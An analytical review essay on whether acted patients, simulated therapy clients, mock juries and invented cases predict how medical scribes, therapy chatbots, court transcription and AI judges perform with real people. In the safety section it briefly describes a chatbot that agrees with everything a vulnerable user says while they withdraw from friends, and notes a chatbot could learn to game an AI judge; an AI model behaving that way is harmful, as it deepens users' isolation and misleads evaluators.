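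Role-players can also make an AI look worse than real patients would, and this may have happened with the people who played customers from task cards. Breda and colleagues cite an experiment by Bean and colleagues in which language models identified the condition about 95% of the time when given a written case, but only 34.5% when a layperson relayed the case in conversation. SymptomAI did much better than 34.5% with people describing their own symptoms, though the models, illnesses and scoring differ too much for a direct comparison.

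In February, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a trial with Included Health, the telehealth company whose scribe was discussed earlier. Subject to ethics approval, the trial would compare Google's AI with standard practice among consenting patients across the United States, providing the control group that the Boston study lacked. No results seem to be public as of early December 2026. Google would also need to test the same version of the AI on actors to show whether tests with actors predict results with patients.

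### AI scribes in acted visits

An AI scribe only listens, so a recording of an acted visit should be a fairer test for it than for a chatbot. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) played eight acted consultations to seven commercial scribes in Bristol and compared each summary with a checked transcript. Every scribe made errors. Omissions made up 83.8% of the errors, and the median number per consultation ranged from 1 to 6 depending on the product. The remaining errors were split about evenly between wrong details and invented ones.

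Four doctors rated how serious each error was. They considered 18.8% of the inventions and 5.3% of the omissions likely to affect care substantially. Omissions still accounted for 60% of the serious errors because they were much more common than inventions.

The error counts depend heavily on which cases are chosen. The median was 5 errors for a consultation about a rash, where the diagnosis was uncertain, and 0 for one about headaches, where the doctor had a clear plan. A clinic that sees many uncertain cases should therefore expect more errors than the average. Actors also played the doctors, and a real doctor might explain findings differently or interrupt more.

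In *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties*, Brunner, Morrissey and colleagues (2026) had 16 real specialists see patients played by actors while two ambient scribes listened. The visits took place at a US Veterans Health Administration simulation center, and the researchers made some of them difficult by adding a translator, a relative or a noisy interruption. The specialists rated the quality of the notes at an average of 36.2 out of 50. This rating can't be compared with the Bristol error counts.

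The specialists also noticed that a scribe had recorded "none" for allergies when nobody had asked about them. Draper and colleagues give a similar example, a note of "no chest pain" after a visit in which chest pain never came up. Two acted tests of different products thus found the same dangerous error before anyone was harmed. Testing without patients could also reveal problems caused by extra voices. Ha, Choon-Kon-Yune and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, added background talk and third speakers to recorded visits in Toronto, which made some transcripts and notes less accurate.

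### AI scribes in real clinics

Real visits have produced higher ratings than the Veterans test. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology*, an outpatient trial, compared AI notes with clinicians' notes from the same 18 appointments. The total scores were higher than the Veterans score as a share of the maximum possible, though the raw numbers are almost the same.

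| | Scribes, acted visits | Scribe, real visits | Clinicians, real visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total score | 36.2 of 50 | 37.06 of 40 | 34.6 of 40 |
| Share of the maximum | 72% | 93% | 87% |
| Accuracy (of 5) | 3.6 | 4.67 | 4.83 |
| Thoroughness (of 5) | 3.4 | 4.56 | 3.94 |
| Organization (of 5) | 3.5 | 4.67 | 3.89 |

The scribes' 21-percentage-point lower score in acted visits cannot be attributed to acting alone. Brunner and colleagues designed their visits as a stress test, the specialists were using the scribes for the first time, and the raters and possibly the products were different. The comparison within the real clinic is fairer because both notes describe the same appointment. The scribe's notes were more thorough than the clinicians' and slightly less accurate, though 18 pairs of notes are too few to be sure about a difference of 0.17 points.

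The result also depends on which human notes the AI's notes are compared with. In *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, the physician-written reference notes scored modestly higher than the AI's. An AI scribe's notes may well score higher than notes a busy clinician typed between patients, but lower than notes a physician wrote as a standard for comparison.

Audits in real clinics usually can't count errors the way the Bristol team did. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used an AI scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of them for omissions, inventions and other errors. These ratings miss anything the scribe left out that the physician had also forgotten, so they can't fairly be compared with a count from a full transcript.

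Some weaknesses showed up only in real use. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review, describes a study by Morey and colleagues of 710 real emergency visits. The AI's notes were about as good as those of human scribes for adults but worse for children. A later Toronto simulation couldn't have shown this difference because its four acted patients were all adults. Physicians in the emergency study also wrote more of the note themselves, and spent more time on it, than with a human scribe.

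That result seems to contradict the Toronto simulation in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation* (Murray, Ha and colleagues, 2026), where AI scribes cut documentation time by 69.1%. But the emergency study compared AI scribes with human scribes, while the Toronto physicians had to type everything themselves when they worked without AI. Murray and colleagues also counted typing, handwriting and pasting as documentation, but not reading the AI's draft. With the AI scribe, the time from the end of the conversation to the finished note rose from 155 to 209 seconds and total visit time fell by about a minute, though both changes could be due to chance.

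The design adds some doubt because all nine physicians saw the same four patients in the same order, and always used the scribe with the second and fourth. If those two patients needed shorter notes, the scribe would appear to be responsible for the difference. A hospital that wants to know whether its doctors will go home earlier should look at the total time, preferably in its own clinics.

Acted visits might still identify the best scribe even if they get the error rate wrong. The emergency medicine review describes a crossover trial by Webb and colleagues in which 18 emergency physicians used two named products, and DAX scored higher than Abridge (39 against 36.5). But Ha and colleagues identify their six scribes only by number, and Brunner and colleagues call theirs A and B, so outsiders can't check whether the products that did best with actors also did best with patients. Publishing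 the names and version numbers would allow this check without sharing any recordings.

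## Do staged or generated therapy sessions predict real ones?

Outsiders can't yet check whether the AI scribe that does best with actors also does best with patients, but counseling researchers have run similar checks on human counselors. Much of their work concerns motivational interviewing, in which the counselor tries to draw out an unsure client's own reasons for changing a habit. Coders score recorded sessions with a published scheme, the MITI, which has four overall ratings from 1 to 5 and counts ten kinds of remark, such as questions and attempts to persuade. The scheme works for both acted and real sessions, so researchers can compare the same counselor's scores in each.

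### The same counselor with actors and with clients

*Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ* (Bard, Forsberg and colleagues, 2023) compared 36 Swedish cattle veterinarians in simulated and real consultations. Each took three phone calls from actors playing farm staff with a problem such as calf diarrhea, and together they recorded 170 real consultations with farmers. Half had taken six workshops in motivational interviewing before making their recordings.

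| Average per recording | With actors | With real clients |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out reasons for change (1 to 5) | 2.63 | 1.58 |
| Partnership (1 to 5) | 3.12 | 2.05 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 2.27 |
| Invitations to collaborate | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Questions | 9.8 | 15.5 |
| Simple reflections | 2.5 | 5.6 |

The veterinarians scored lower with real clients on three of the four overall ratings, but they repeated clients' statements back to them (simple reflections) more than twice as often.

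The actors may not be the main reason for the difference. Each acted call covered one problem by phone, while a farm visit could cover several, with animals and staff competing for attention. The actors also had instructions to start undecided, which suits motivational interviewing. Real farmers already knew their veterinarian and may have expected to be told what to do. In addition, 81% of acted calls were between people of the same sex, compared with 44% of real consultations.

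Inflated scores can still rank people correctly if everyone's scores are inflated equally. Bard and colleagues conclude that the ranking was similar in both settings, because only 5 of the 36 participants moved between four skill groups. But the 18 untrained veterinarians formed a separate group in both settings, so only the other 18 participants could move. Of those, 13 stayed in the same group, compared with about six expected if they had been sorted randomly into groups of these sizes. Kappa for these 18 is 0.58, which is moderate agreement.

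The researchers also set lower thresholds for the real consultations so that the veterinarians would still spread across the groups. To reach the top group, a veterinarian needed a score above 3 for drawing out reasons for change with actors, but only above 2 with real clients. If a training program used the same pass mark in both settings, many people who passed with actors would therefore fail with real clients.

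Results from veterinarians are limited evidence about therapy. The veterinarians were discussing cattle rather than a client's despair, and few of them got past beginner level in the method. Including untrained people also makes ranking easier, just as including one terrible system makes an AI test look better than it is.

Bard and colleagues review two earlier studies of therapists that are more relevant and less encouraging. *Correspondence of motivational interviewing adherence and competence ratings* (Decker and colleagues, 2013) found correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 between therapists' scores with actors and their scores with real clients, and poor agreement on who met the performance standard. *Evaluating therapist adherence in motivational interviewing by comparing performance with standardized and real patients* (Imel and colleagues, 2014) found an average correlation of 0.4, ranging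 from 0.04 to 0.75.

To see what these correlations mean for choosing between two therapists, assume that both sets of scores follow a normal distribution. The chance that the one who does better with actors also does better with real clients is then

$$\frac{1}{2}+\frac{\arcsin r}{\pi}.$$

This is 52% for a correlation of 0.05, 59% for 0.27 and 63% for 0.4. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time.

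These figures could be unfair to the actors. Imel and colleagues also found that a therapist's scores varied much less from one actor to another than from one real patient to another. If researchers score only a few real sessions, a therapist who happens to get difficult clients will look worse than usual, and this noise lowers the correlation:

$$r_{\text{observed}}=r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_{\text{acted}}\,\rho_{\text{real}}}$$

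Each $\rho$ is a score's reliability, the share of its variation that comes from lasting differences between therapists. If the true correlation were 0.7 and the reliabilities were 0.8 for acted sessions and 0.4 for real ones, researchers would observe a correlation of about 0.4. Scoring more real sessions per therapist would show whether unreliable scores lowered the observed correlation. Scoring many sessions should be easier with a chatbot, which can talk to hundreds of clients while its software stays the same.

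### Does a good role-play predict better results?

A skill score matters mainly if clients of high scorers do better. In the veterinary study, farmers whose veterinarian scored in the top group on calls with actors made 1.55 times as many statements in favor of change as farmers with an untrained veterinarian (95% confidence interval 1.12 to 2.1). Grouping veterinarians by their real consultations instead gave a ratio of 1.48, so the acted calls predicted this outcome about as well as the real recordings.

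This result is weak, however, because the top group had only six veterinarians and the share of farmers' statements that favored change barely differed between groups. Farmers whose veterinarians were more skilled may have just talked more about change, both for and against.

*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* (Bergvall, Linde and colleagues, 2024) compared therapists' performance in a role-play with their patients' improvement in cognitive behavioral therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits. At two clinics in Stockholm, 29 therapists each did a role-play with a standardized patient, and 76% reached the usual threshold for competence. Twenty-three of the therapists then treated 85 patients with depression or anxiety disorders. The patients improved substantially on average, but those whose therapists had done better in the role-play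 didn't improve more.

The study was too small to rule out a useful relationship. As a rough guide, a correlation across 23 therapists has to exceed about 0.41 to be statistically significant. Bergvall and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of CBT studies in which competence correlated with outcome at 0.38 for depression and 0.24 for mixed disorders. Most studies of whether competence predicts outcome rated real sessions. So even a role-play that measured competence perfectly might predict recovery only modestly.

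*Therapist competence, therapy quality, and therapist training* separates a therapist's ability to carry out a treatment from the quality of the therapy patients actually get. Role-plays are well suited to checking ability after training, but the only direct way to assess quality is to rate real sessions. A chatbot might skillfully challenge a distorted belief when a simulated client states it outright, but never get the chance to with a real client who wants to talk about something else.

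Real recordings are a selective sample too. Of the 130 patients the Stockholm clinics told about the study, 38 declined, 18 of them because they were uncomfortable with having a session recorded. Some cited social anxiety. A test set of real recordings will therefore tend to leave out people who are uncomfortable being recorded, and they may be the hardest clients to get talking.

### Generated sessions and "real" ones

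Language models can now write both sides of a therapy session. In *Feel the Difference?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared such sessions with RealCBT, their collection of 76 CBT sessions from YouTube, Vimeo and similar sites. The generated sessions came from CACTUS, a public set of 31,564 conversations. The researchers compared the 58 videos about anxiety, self-esteem or relationships with ten samples of generated sessions that had the same mix of problems.

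They measured emotion with a dictionary that scores words from −1 to 1 for valence (how pleasant), arousal (how intense) and dominance (how much in control). They averaged each speaker's scores over a ten-word window, moving it forward one word at a time, to produce an emotional curve. They then measured how much the curve varied and how fast it returned to its usual level after a swing. The method is crude because it scores words individually, so "happy" gets the same score even in "not happy."

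Human counselors varied more than generated ones in arousal and valence, with effect sizes of 0.41 and 0.42. If these are the usual effect sizes for the statistical test used, a randomly chosen human counselor would vary more than a generated one about 74% of the time. For arousal over the whole conversation, the effect size was 0.84, close to the maximum of about 0.86 for groups of this size, which means nearly every human session varied more in arousal than nearly every generated one.

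A tester replaces the counselor with a chatbot and keeps the simulated client, so the results for clients matter more, but they are less clear. Human clients varied significantly more in arousal than generated clients in only six of the ten comparisons, and generated clients tended to vary more in valence. The most consistent difference was that generated clients' valence returned to normal faster (effect size 0.40, significant in all ten comparisons). Tests with such clients may therefore include little lasting distress.

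Wang and colleagues also correlated the emotional curves of different clients. For valence, the average correlation was 0.014 between a human client and a generated one, and 0.015 between two human clients. They take the first figure as a sign that language models fail to reproduce real emotional patterns, but the second shows that a generated client resembled a human one about as much as another human did. The correlation between two generated clients was higher, at 0.215. This is more worrying for testers because it suggests that generated clients partly follow a common pattern, in which case a hundred of them would test a chatbot less thoroughly than a hundred people would.

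It's also doubtful that all the "real" clients were patients. The researchers chose videos labeled as CBT sessions, and concluded from details such as views, likes and channel owners that professionals had conducted them. But the client in such a session could be an actor or a colleague, and people who teach therapy have good reason to post demonstrations. Few patients would want their sessions on YouTube. If most of the videos are demonstrations, the study's reference sessions are also staged, and it mainly compares people acting as clients with language models doing the same. The researchers could ask the channel owners which clients were patients and repeat the analysis on those sessions alone.

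### Chatbots with simulated clients

*TherapyGym* (Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, 2026) tests therapy chatbots by having them talk to simulated clients. A language model plays each client, starting from a profile in Patient-ψ, an existing simulator, that lists the client's core beliefs, automatic thoughts and typical behavior. The chatbot and client take five turns each, which the researchers equate to 10 to 15 minutes of online therapy.

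Another language model then scores the transcript on 11 skills from a standard scale for CBT therapists, such as setting an agenda and assigning homework. It also checks for four kinds of unsafe behavior: giving medical opinions or recommending medication, and failing to address a crisis, abuse, or serious trouble functioning in daily life.

To check the judge, two licensed practitioners rated 116 of these conversations. The judge's skill scores had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with theirs, which is respectable because human raters had a reliability of only 0.59 in an early study of the scale. The judge's scores also distinguished good sessions from bad ones among 133 led by human clinicians. These checks support the judge's scores, but they don't show whether the simulated clients behave like real ones.

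The researchers also used the judge's scores to train a chatbot. Human experts' average rating of its skill rose from 0.15 to 0.57 out of 1, and its rate of safety violations fell from 0.38 to 0.20. The experts' ratings make it unlikely that the chatbot had merely learned to get high scores from the judge. But it practiced on simulated clients, so it could have learned responses that work better with them than with real ones.

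The choice of patient simulator can change the client behavior a chatbot encounters. *PatientHub* (Sabour, Ng and Huang, 2026) put 16 patient simulators into one software framework and ran five versions on the same 50 client profiles. Each simulated client met a competent CBT therapist and a deliberately dismissive one, both played by language models. A language model scored each client from 1 to 5 on showing appropriate resistance instead of opening up too easily.

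| Simulator | Resistance to competent therapist | Resistance to dismissive therapist | Reply length with competent therapist (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient-ψ | 2.44 | 2.88 | 86.0 |
| MindVoyager | 2.44 | 2.70 | 96.5 |
| Eeyore | 2.60 | 3.04 | 14.8 |
| ψ-Doh | 3.22 | 3.28 | 53.0 |
| CARS | 3.70 | 3.74 | 26.0 |

All five client simulators got similar scores for sticking to the facts in their profiles when the therapist was competent, but they differed widely in resistance and in how much they said. Only clients in CARS could end the session, and with the dismissive therapist they left after an average of 5.1 of the 15 turns. Real clients can leave too, so a test in which the client has to stay can't show whether a chatbot drives people away.

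Sabour and colleagues warn that language models' ratings of realism can differ from experts' ratings or even reverse them. The table is therefore better evidence that the simulators differ than that any of them is accurate.

### What does 40 out of 40 show?

In a check of TherapyGym's simulated clients, a rater matched 40 of 40 conversations to the right client profiles. The lower 95% confidence limit on the rater's success rate is about 93%, so luck is not a plausible explanation. The simulated clients therefore reliably express their profiles, and the profiles are distinct enough to tell apart.

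But like the accuracy check on the simulated antidepressant patients, this one compares the simulator with its own instructions, not with people. A perfect match could be a bad sign, because a client who reveals enough in five replies to be identified with certainty may be unusually open. Real clients can take weeks to mention what is bothering them. A better check would be to give clinicians the early part of real sessions and count how often they could match those to the clients' case notes. If they matched 25 of 40 real clients, a score of 40 of 40 for the simulated clients would suggest that the simulated ones disclose too much.

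Matching a profile also doesn't measure variety. In *SimAI*, Li, Narang and colleagues (2026) gave several simulators the same 45 short profiles and ran each profile four times. Patient-ψ, the simulator behind TherapyGym's clients, scored 0.972 out of 1 for agreement with the profile, slightly above the 0.941 of the researchers' own simulator, also called SimAI. But Patient-ψ's clients varied much less between runs than SimAI's. Two people with the same diagnosis and a similar history can react very differently to the same question, and a simulator that always produces the most obvious reaction would miss this.

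More varied simulated patients aren't necessarily more realistic, because a simulator could invent differences that real clients don't show. Thirty mental health professionals and trainees interviewed the simulated patients and gave SimAI the highest average rating for authenticity. This is evidence that SimAI is realistic, but not that its sessions predict real ones (criterion validity).

### Suicide risk and real users

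Only real users can show whether a therapy chatbot makes people feel better. Huang and colleagues cite a randomized trial by Heinz and colleagues (2025) in which a chatbot called Therabot significantly reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety. A simulated client has no symptoms to relieve, so a high score for CBT skill can't replace evidence from a trial like this. The Stockholm study also suggests that skill in a staged session may be a poor predictor of recovery.

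An average improvement is weak evidence about rare failures, though, because a chatbot could help nearly all its users and still respond badly to the few who become suicidal. If 1 in 500 users had a suicidal crisis during a trial, a trial that gave the chatbot to 200 people would have a 67% chance of including no crises. To show with 95% confidence that the chatbot misses fewer than 10% of crises, researchers would need 29 crises without a miss, which at that rate would take about 14,500 users. With one miss, they would need 46 crises and about 23,000 users.

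Researchers also have good reasons to keep people in danger out of a study. Bergvall and colleagues excluded patients with acute suicidal thoughts even though human therapists provided the treatment, and the Boston study of AMIE excluded people with mental health complaints. Such studies provide little evidence about safety for the people at highest risk, even if they record no safety problems.

A tester can generate a thousand simulated crises in a day, which makes simulated clients a good first test. A chatbot that ignores a simulated client's clear statement of suicidal intent shouldn't be talking to patients. Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it, because real people may hint at suicidal intent, joke about it or deny it when asked.

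Some failures also take time to appear. Over several weeks, a user may withdraw from friends and rely more on a chatbot that agrees with everything they say, even though no single conversation looks alarming. TherapyGym's five replies are too few to show this. In SimAI, prolonged conversations between AI systems and simulated vulnerable users revealed safety failures, including risks linked to psychosis. Longer simulations can therefore reveal dangers that short ones miss, but they can't show how often real users get into such conversations.

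Monitoring a chatbot after release covers far more people than a trial, but someone has to find the failures. Where there were enough examples to measure, TherapyGym's judge caught 90% of the problems that experts had marked. Its F1 score, which combines that share with the share of alarms that are correct, was only 0.55, which implies that more than half of its alarms were false.

False alarms become a bigger burden when real problems are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 conversations contain a crisis that the chatbot missed, and a judge catches 90 of them but also flags 5% of the rest. Clinicians would have to read about 5,085 conversations to find those 90, and do so before the service deletes the transcripts.

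Even careful readers of a transcript would miss what happens outside the chat. A user who stops writing may have recovered, lost interest or attempted suicide, and the transcript looks the same in each case. To find out which, a service would have to contact people who leave or get permission to check hospital and death records.

We can estimate how many crises a chatbot will miss by multiplying the rate of crises among real users by the share it misses in simulation, but an error in either number makes the estimate wrong. If 1 in 500 users has a crisis and the chatbot misses 5% of simulated crises, the estimate is 100 missed crises per million users. If it misses 20% of real ones, the true number is 400. Running more simulated crises would make the 5% more precise but wouldn't reveal this error. To find it, clinicians would have to review how the chatbot handled some real crises, which none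 of the three simulator studies did.

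## Do mock hearings and invented cases predict performance in court?

Researchers can rarely watch real juries deliberate, so they have argued for about fifty years over whether mock jurors are a fair substitute. Mock-jury research is the closest human precedent for testing courtroom AI on invented cases. Part of the argument is about how realistic a mock trial needs to be. The rest is about how much it matters that, even in a realistic mock trial, no defendant's future depends on the verdict.

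### Students and written trials

Most mock juries are not much like real ones. In *The Ecological Validity of Jury Simulations*, Bornstein (1999) counted 113 jury simulations published over 20 years in a leading journal of law and psychology. About 65% used students as jurors, 55% presented the trial in writing, and only two used live actors.

Bornstein then reviewed studies that compared these shortcuts with more realistic methods. In 5 of 26 studies, students reached different verdicts from other adults and were usually more lenient. The way the trial was presented affected verdicts in 3 of 11 studies. In two of these, people convicted more often after a recording of the trial than after reading about it, and in the third they convicted less often.

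Bornstein found this reassuring, and it is for many purposes. Researchers usually want to know whether something such as expert testimony changes verdicts, and only 2 of the 26 studies found that the effect depended on who the jurors were.

However, finding no significant difference doesn't show that two groups are the same. If students convicted 50% of the time and other adults 60%, a study with 60 people in each group would detect the difference only about one time in five. If the choice of jurors never mattered, 5 or more of 26 studies would find a difference by chance only about 1% of the time, assuming one test per study. So the choice probably matters in some cases, and it's hard to know in advance which ones.

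These studies also compare one simulation with another, so their reference is itself staged. Evidence from real jurors is scarcer, but some of it agrees with the simulations. Bornstein cites interviews showing that real jurors, like mock jurors, often misunderstand the judge's instructions.

### When the verdict doesn't count

In *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986), the US Supreme Court discounted mock-jury research on death penalty cases partly because the participants were "not actual jurors sworn under oath." Bornstein and McCabe (2005), in *Jurors of the Absurd?*, found only five experiments that had tested whether real consequences change jurors' decisions.

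| Case | Why the decision seemed to count | Compared with role-players |
|---|---|---|
| Ten federal criminal trials | These were the real juries | Fewer convictions |
| Student accused of stealing an exam | Researchers said the hearing was real | More convictions |
| Student accused of vandalism | Researchers said the hearing was real | No difference |
| Student accused of plagiarism | The department head supposedly wanted advice | Same average penalty, but only this group was more lenient after mitigating testimony |
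| Student accused of cheating | Researchers said the verdict was binding | More convictions, but only if the evidence was weak and the jurors chose the punishment |

The results conflict, and most of the experiments have obvious weaknesses. The role-players at the federal trials sat in the courtroom throughout and then deliberated. But one group came straight from the jury pool without being questioned by the lawyers, and the other was made up of people the lawyers had rejected. They may have convicted more often than the real jurors because they were different kinds of people. In the plagiarism experiment, only 30% of the participants who were told the case was real fully believed it.

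The vandalism experiment was more convincing. One of the researchers' helpers posed as a juror and got herself excused by saying she had read about the case. Only 7 of the 108 participants who were supposed to believe the story showed any suspicion or misunderstanding. This experiment found no difference, but at most a student's discipline record seemed to be at stake.

MacCoun (2005), in *Comparing Legal Factfinders*, answers the Supreme Court's objection with decision theory. Suppose a juror thinks the defendant is guilty with probability $p$. Let $C_I$ be the cost of convicting an innocent person and $C_G$ the cost of acquitting a guilty one. Convicting then has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_I$ and acquitting has an expected cost of $pC_G$, so the juror should convict if

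$$p>\frac{C_I}{C_I+C_G}.$$

If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the probability of guilt needed to convict is 90%. Real stakes make a wrongful conviction worse, but they also make it worse to release someone dangerous. If both errors become ten times worse, the threshold stays at 90%. If wrongful convictions become 20 times worse and wrongful acquittals only 10 times, it rises to about 95%. MacCoun sees no particular reason to expect such an uneven change.

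This is good evidence against the assumption that mock jurors must convict too easily. But it doesn't show that they convict at the right rate, or explain why mitigating testimony mattered only to the students who thought they were advising on a real case. MacCoun accepts that realism could change how strongly a factor affects verdicts, but doubts that mock and real jurors reason in fundamentally different ways.

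Mock jurors may therefore be good enough to test an AI that predicts which of two arguments a jury will find more persuasive. If the AI predicts the chance of conviction, the tester should compare its predictions with real verdicts, which are public.

### Mock jurors at real trials

Studies of mock jurors and real jurors can reach opposite conclusions. According to Ross (2024), in *Mock Juries, Real Trials*, a British review of mock-jury research found "overwhelming evidence" that jurors believe myths about rape, such as false ideas about how a real victim would behave. But researchers at University College London surveyed real jurors after trials and found that hardly any believed such myths. The Scottish government relied on the review and introduced legislation for a pilot of judge-only trials for serious sexual offenses.

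Neither method settles the question. The review covered 28 studies of whether these myths make people reluctant to convict. It reports that 25 found a link, but only 2 of the 28 included deliberation, which could weaken the myths or strengthen them. In a more realistic Scottish study, mock jurors often challenged one another's myths. In surveys, real jurors may give the answers they think are respectable.

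Ross suggests having mock jurors watch real trials, then deliberate separately from the real jury. Oxford researchers did this at 30 trials half a century ago, and *Whats Happening in the Jury Room?* analyzed videotaped deliberations by such "shadow juries" in 18 Korean cases from 2010 and 2011. Researchers can avoid relying on volunteers by recruiting people who were called for jury service but not selected.

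Shadow juries would be useful to AI testers too. They discuss a real case with real witnesses, and researchers can record their discussions without intruding on the real jury. Comparing the two juries' verdicts over enough trials would show how much it matters that the shadow jury's verdict has no consequences, although ten or twenty trials would be too few.

### Transcribing hearings

Courts need simulation less for testing transcription, because many already record their hearings. The usual measure is the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (2026) reports that the best system has an error rate of around 2% on read speech and 5% to 12% on spontaneous speech. At 150 words a minute, the transcript of an hour of speech would contain about 180 errors if the speech were read and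 450 to 1,080 if it were spontaneous.

Those figures come from curated test sets, and a hearing can be harder. Background noise, people talking over one another, distance from the microphone, slang, emotional speech and unfamiliar dialects can all affect accuracy. Actors reading a script into good microphones would avoid most of these problems.

*The State of Commercial Automatic French Legal Speech Recognition Systems* (2024) used a better design, running the same commercial systems on about 6 hours of judgments that judges read aloud and about 24 hours of recordings, mainly testimony, from a Quebec public inquiry. Court reporters had transcribed both, and the paper calculated separate error rates for each. A scripted mock hearing would probably sound more like the judgments than the testimony, so a court that tested only on scripted hearings could underestimate how many errors the systems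 would make in real ones.

An average over a whole hearing can also hide the errors that matter most. If a witness speaks 10% of the words and the system gets 30% of them wrong, but only 4% of everyone else's, the overall error rate is only 6.6%. The word error rate also counts every mistake equally, so dropping "not" from "I did not sign it" counts the same as dropping "um."

Real recordings can help fix some of these errors. Saadany and Orăsan (2022), in *Better Transcription of UK Supreme Court Hearings*, adapted a general speech recognition system to legal language and added common legal phrases. This lowered the word error rate and avoided some critical mistakes with legal terms. But Supreme Court hearings are mostly lawyers and judges discussing the law, so they are a poor test of how well a system transcribes a frightened witness.

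The Law Gazette reported in April 2026 that the courts service in England and Wales would test the accuracy of its own transcription system, Justice Transcribe, on Crown Court proceedings, which include serious criminal trials. The government had already piloted transcription software with immigration and asylum judges and called the early findings "encouraging." The Justice AI Unit, part of the Ministry of Justice, describes the system's transcripts as accurate, but a court needs to know the error rate for each kind of speaker.

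In March, justice minister Sackman (2026, *HM Courts and Tribunals Service*) said in answer to a parliamentary question that decisions on expanding the technology would depend on evaluations of quality, efficiency and user experience. Results from other settings are a poor substitute for such evaluations. Scottish Legal News' *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time* (2026) reports an official estimate that Justice Transcribe could save probation staff 450,000 hours a year, but time saved on meeting notes may have little to do with how accurately the system transcribes a cross-examination.

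The New Law Journal reports that the Law Society, which represents solicitors, wants any official research to cover fairness as well as accuracy, and wants courts to keep the audio so that people can check transcripts. Courts could then also run each new version of the software on the same hearings.

The French and Supreme Court studies used real proceedings, so neither shows whether a mock hearing would have predicted the same error rates. To find out, a court could stage a hearing in one of its courtrooms, with the usual microphones and some unscripted argument, and compare the software's error rates with those from a random sample of real hearings in the same room. If the rates were close for each kind of speaker, the court could use staged hearings to test software for closed proceedings.

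### Deciding invented cases

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o as a judge by giving it an invented war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The appeal had four versions, in which the defendant was either sympathetic or not and the lower court's decision either followed precedent or didn't. GPT-4o applied the precedent and ignored whether the defendant was sympathetic, as law students had. The federal judges were influenced by sympathy.

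This design lets researchers change one detail at a time, which they can't do with real appeals, where the sympathetic defendant may also have the better lawyer. But with only 31 judges, the margin of error on the difference could be as large as 35 percentage points if about half of them saw each kind of defendant.

Critics objected that a war crimes appeal is nothing like a judge's normal work. *Silicon Formalism* (2026), a follow-up to *Judge AI*, therefore used a more ordinary dispute about which jurisdiction's law applies. This time neither GPT-5 nor the human judges favored the more sympathetic party. If sympathy influences judges in one invented case but not in another, researchers need many cases before they can say how sympathy generally affects a human or AI judge.

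The human judges were also role-playing, so agreement between an AI and these judges would show only that the AI can imitate judges in an experiment. The original experiments were also published years ago, so a model's training data may include accounts of them.

Invented appeals also leave out much of what makes trials difficult. An appeal usually takes most of the facts as settled, while a trial judge may have to decide which of two witnesses to believe, notice that a document is missing, or work out what happened from a pile of text messages. People without lawyers may not know which facts help them. A tenant might complain about a rude landlord and never mention that the heating was broken. Someone writing a test case would normally include the heating because it matters legally, so the AI wouldn't have to ask.

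*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) comes closer to an argued case. AI advocates of differing ability argued before 20 AI judges (different models, or the same model with different settings) to test how easily the judges could be persuaded. This is relevant when only one side can afford a good lawyer. But even a weak AI advocate probably writes a more organized argument than a tenant with no legal training, so the test could understate the disadvantage of having no lawyer.

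Some of these gaps could be closed with real case files. Scottish Legal News also reports that the Ministry of Justice plans to give Crown Court judges AI assistants that analyze case material and identify cases that are ready for trial. The ministry can check the AI's judgments of readiness by seeing whether those cases go ahead. Checking whether an AI's verdict is right is much harder. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also well behind current models, so these experiments are more useful as examples of how to test AI judges than as evidence of what AI can do now.

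### Staged lies and real testimony

Researchers know who is lying in a laboratory study because they told those people to lie, but they usually don't know who is lying in court. MacCoun points out that if courts had an independent way to establish the facts, they probably wouldn't need trials to decide them.

Most research on automated lie detection uses staged or artificial lies. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) reviewed studies of lie detection from words and found that about 42% of reports used fake reviews and 64% studied outright fabrication. Real liars often tell a mostly true story and change or leave out one important part. A detector that can identify invented hotel reviews may fail to detect a lie that leaves ten minutes out of an otherwise true account of an evening.

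The best-known courtroom dataset contains 121 video clips averaging 28 seconds. According to *SVC 2025* (2025), its creators labeled 61 clips deceptive and 60 truthful based on guilty verdicts, acquittals and exonerations. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports that its system labeled 87.8% of these clips correctly. But when the researchers trained it on two other datasets and tested it on a third, accuracy averaged 60.1%. People distinguish lies from truth correctly about 54% of the time, according to research cited in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025).

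These scores do not show that AI detects real lies better than staged ones. The 60.1% comes from tests on datasets the system had not trained on. If the system had trained on other courtroom clips before scoring 87.8%, as is common with this dataset, it could have learned to recognize particular people or trials. The 121 clips show only 56 speakers, and some come from famous cases. They also include testimony from exonerated people and statements from crime programs, so the setting alone might reveal whether a speaker is lying.

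The labels are a bigger problem. A guilty defendant can tell the truth throughout a 28-second clip, and an honest witness can be wrong. If the labels are wrong for 10% of clips, a perfect lie detector would score 90%. A system that copied the jury's mistakes could score higher by predicting whom jurors believe rather than who is lying.

Two studies test the same models on courtroom clips and on other kinds of lies, which is fairer than comparing different systems. *Hidden in Plain Sight* uses laboratory videos and fake reviews for comparison, and *Semantics of Subterfuge* (2026) compares two legal datasets with five general ones. But neither is a clean paired comparison of staged and real lies. Both use courtroom clips with labels based on trial outcomes, and any difference in accuracy could come from higher stakes, a different kind of lie or worse labels.

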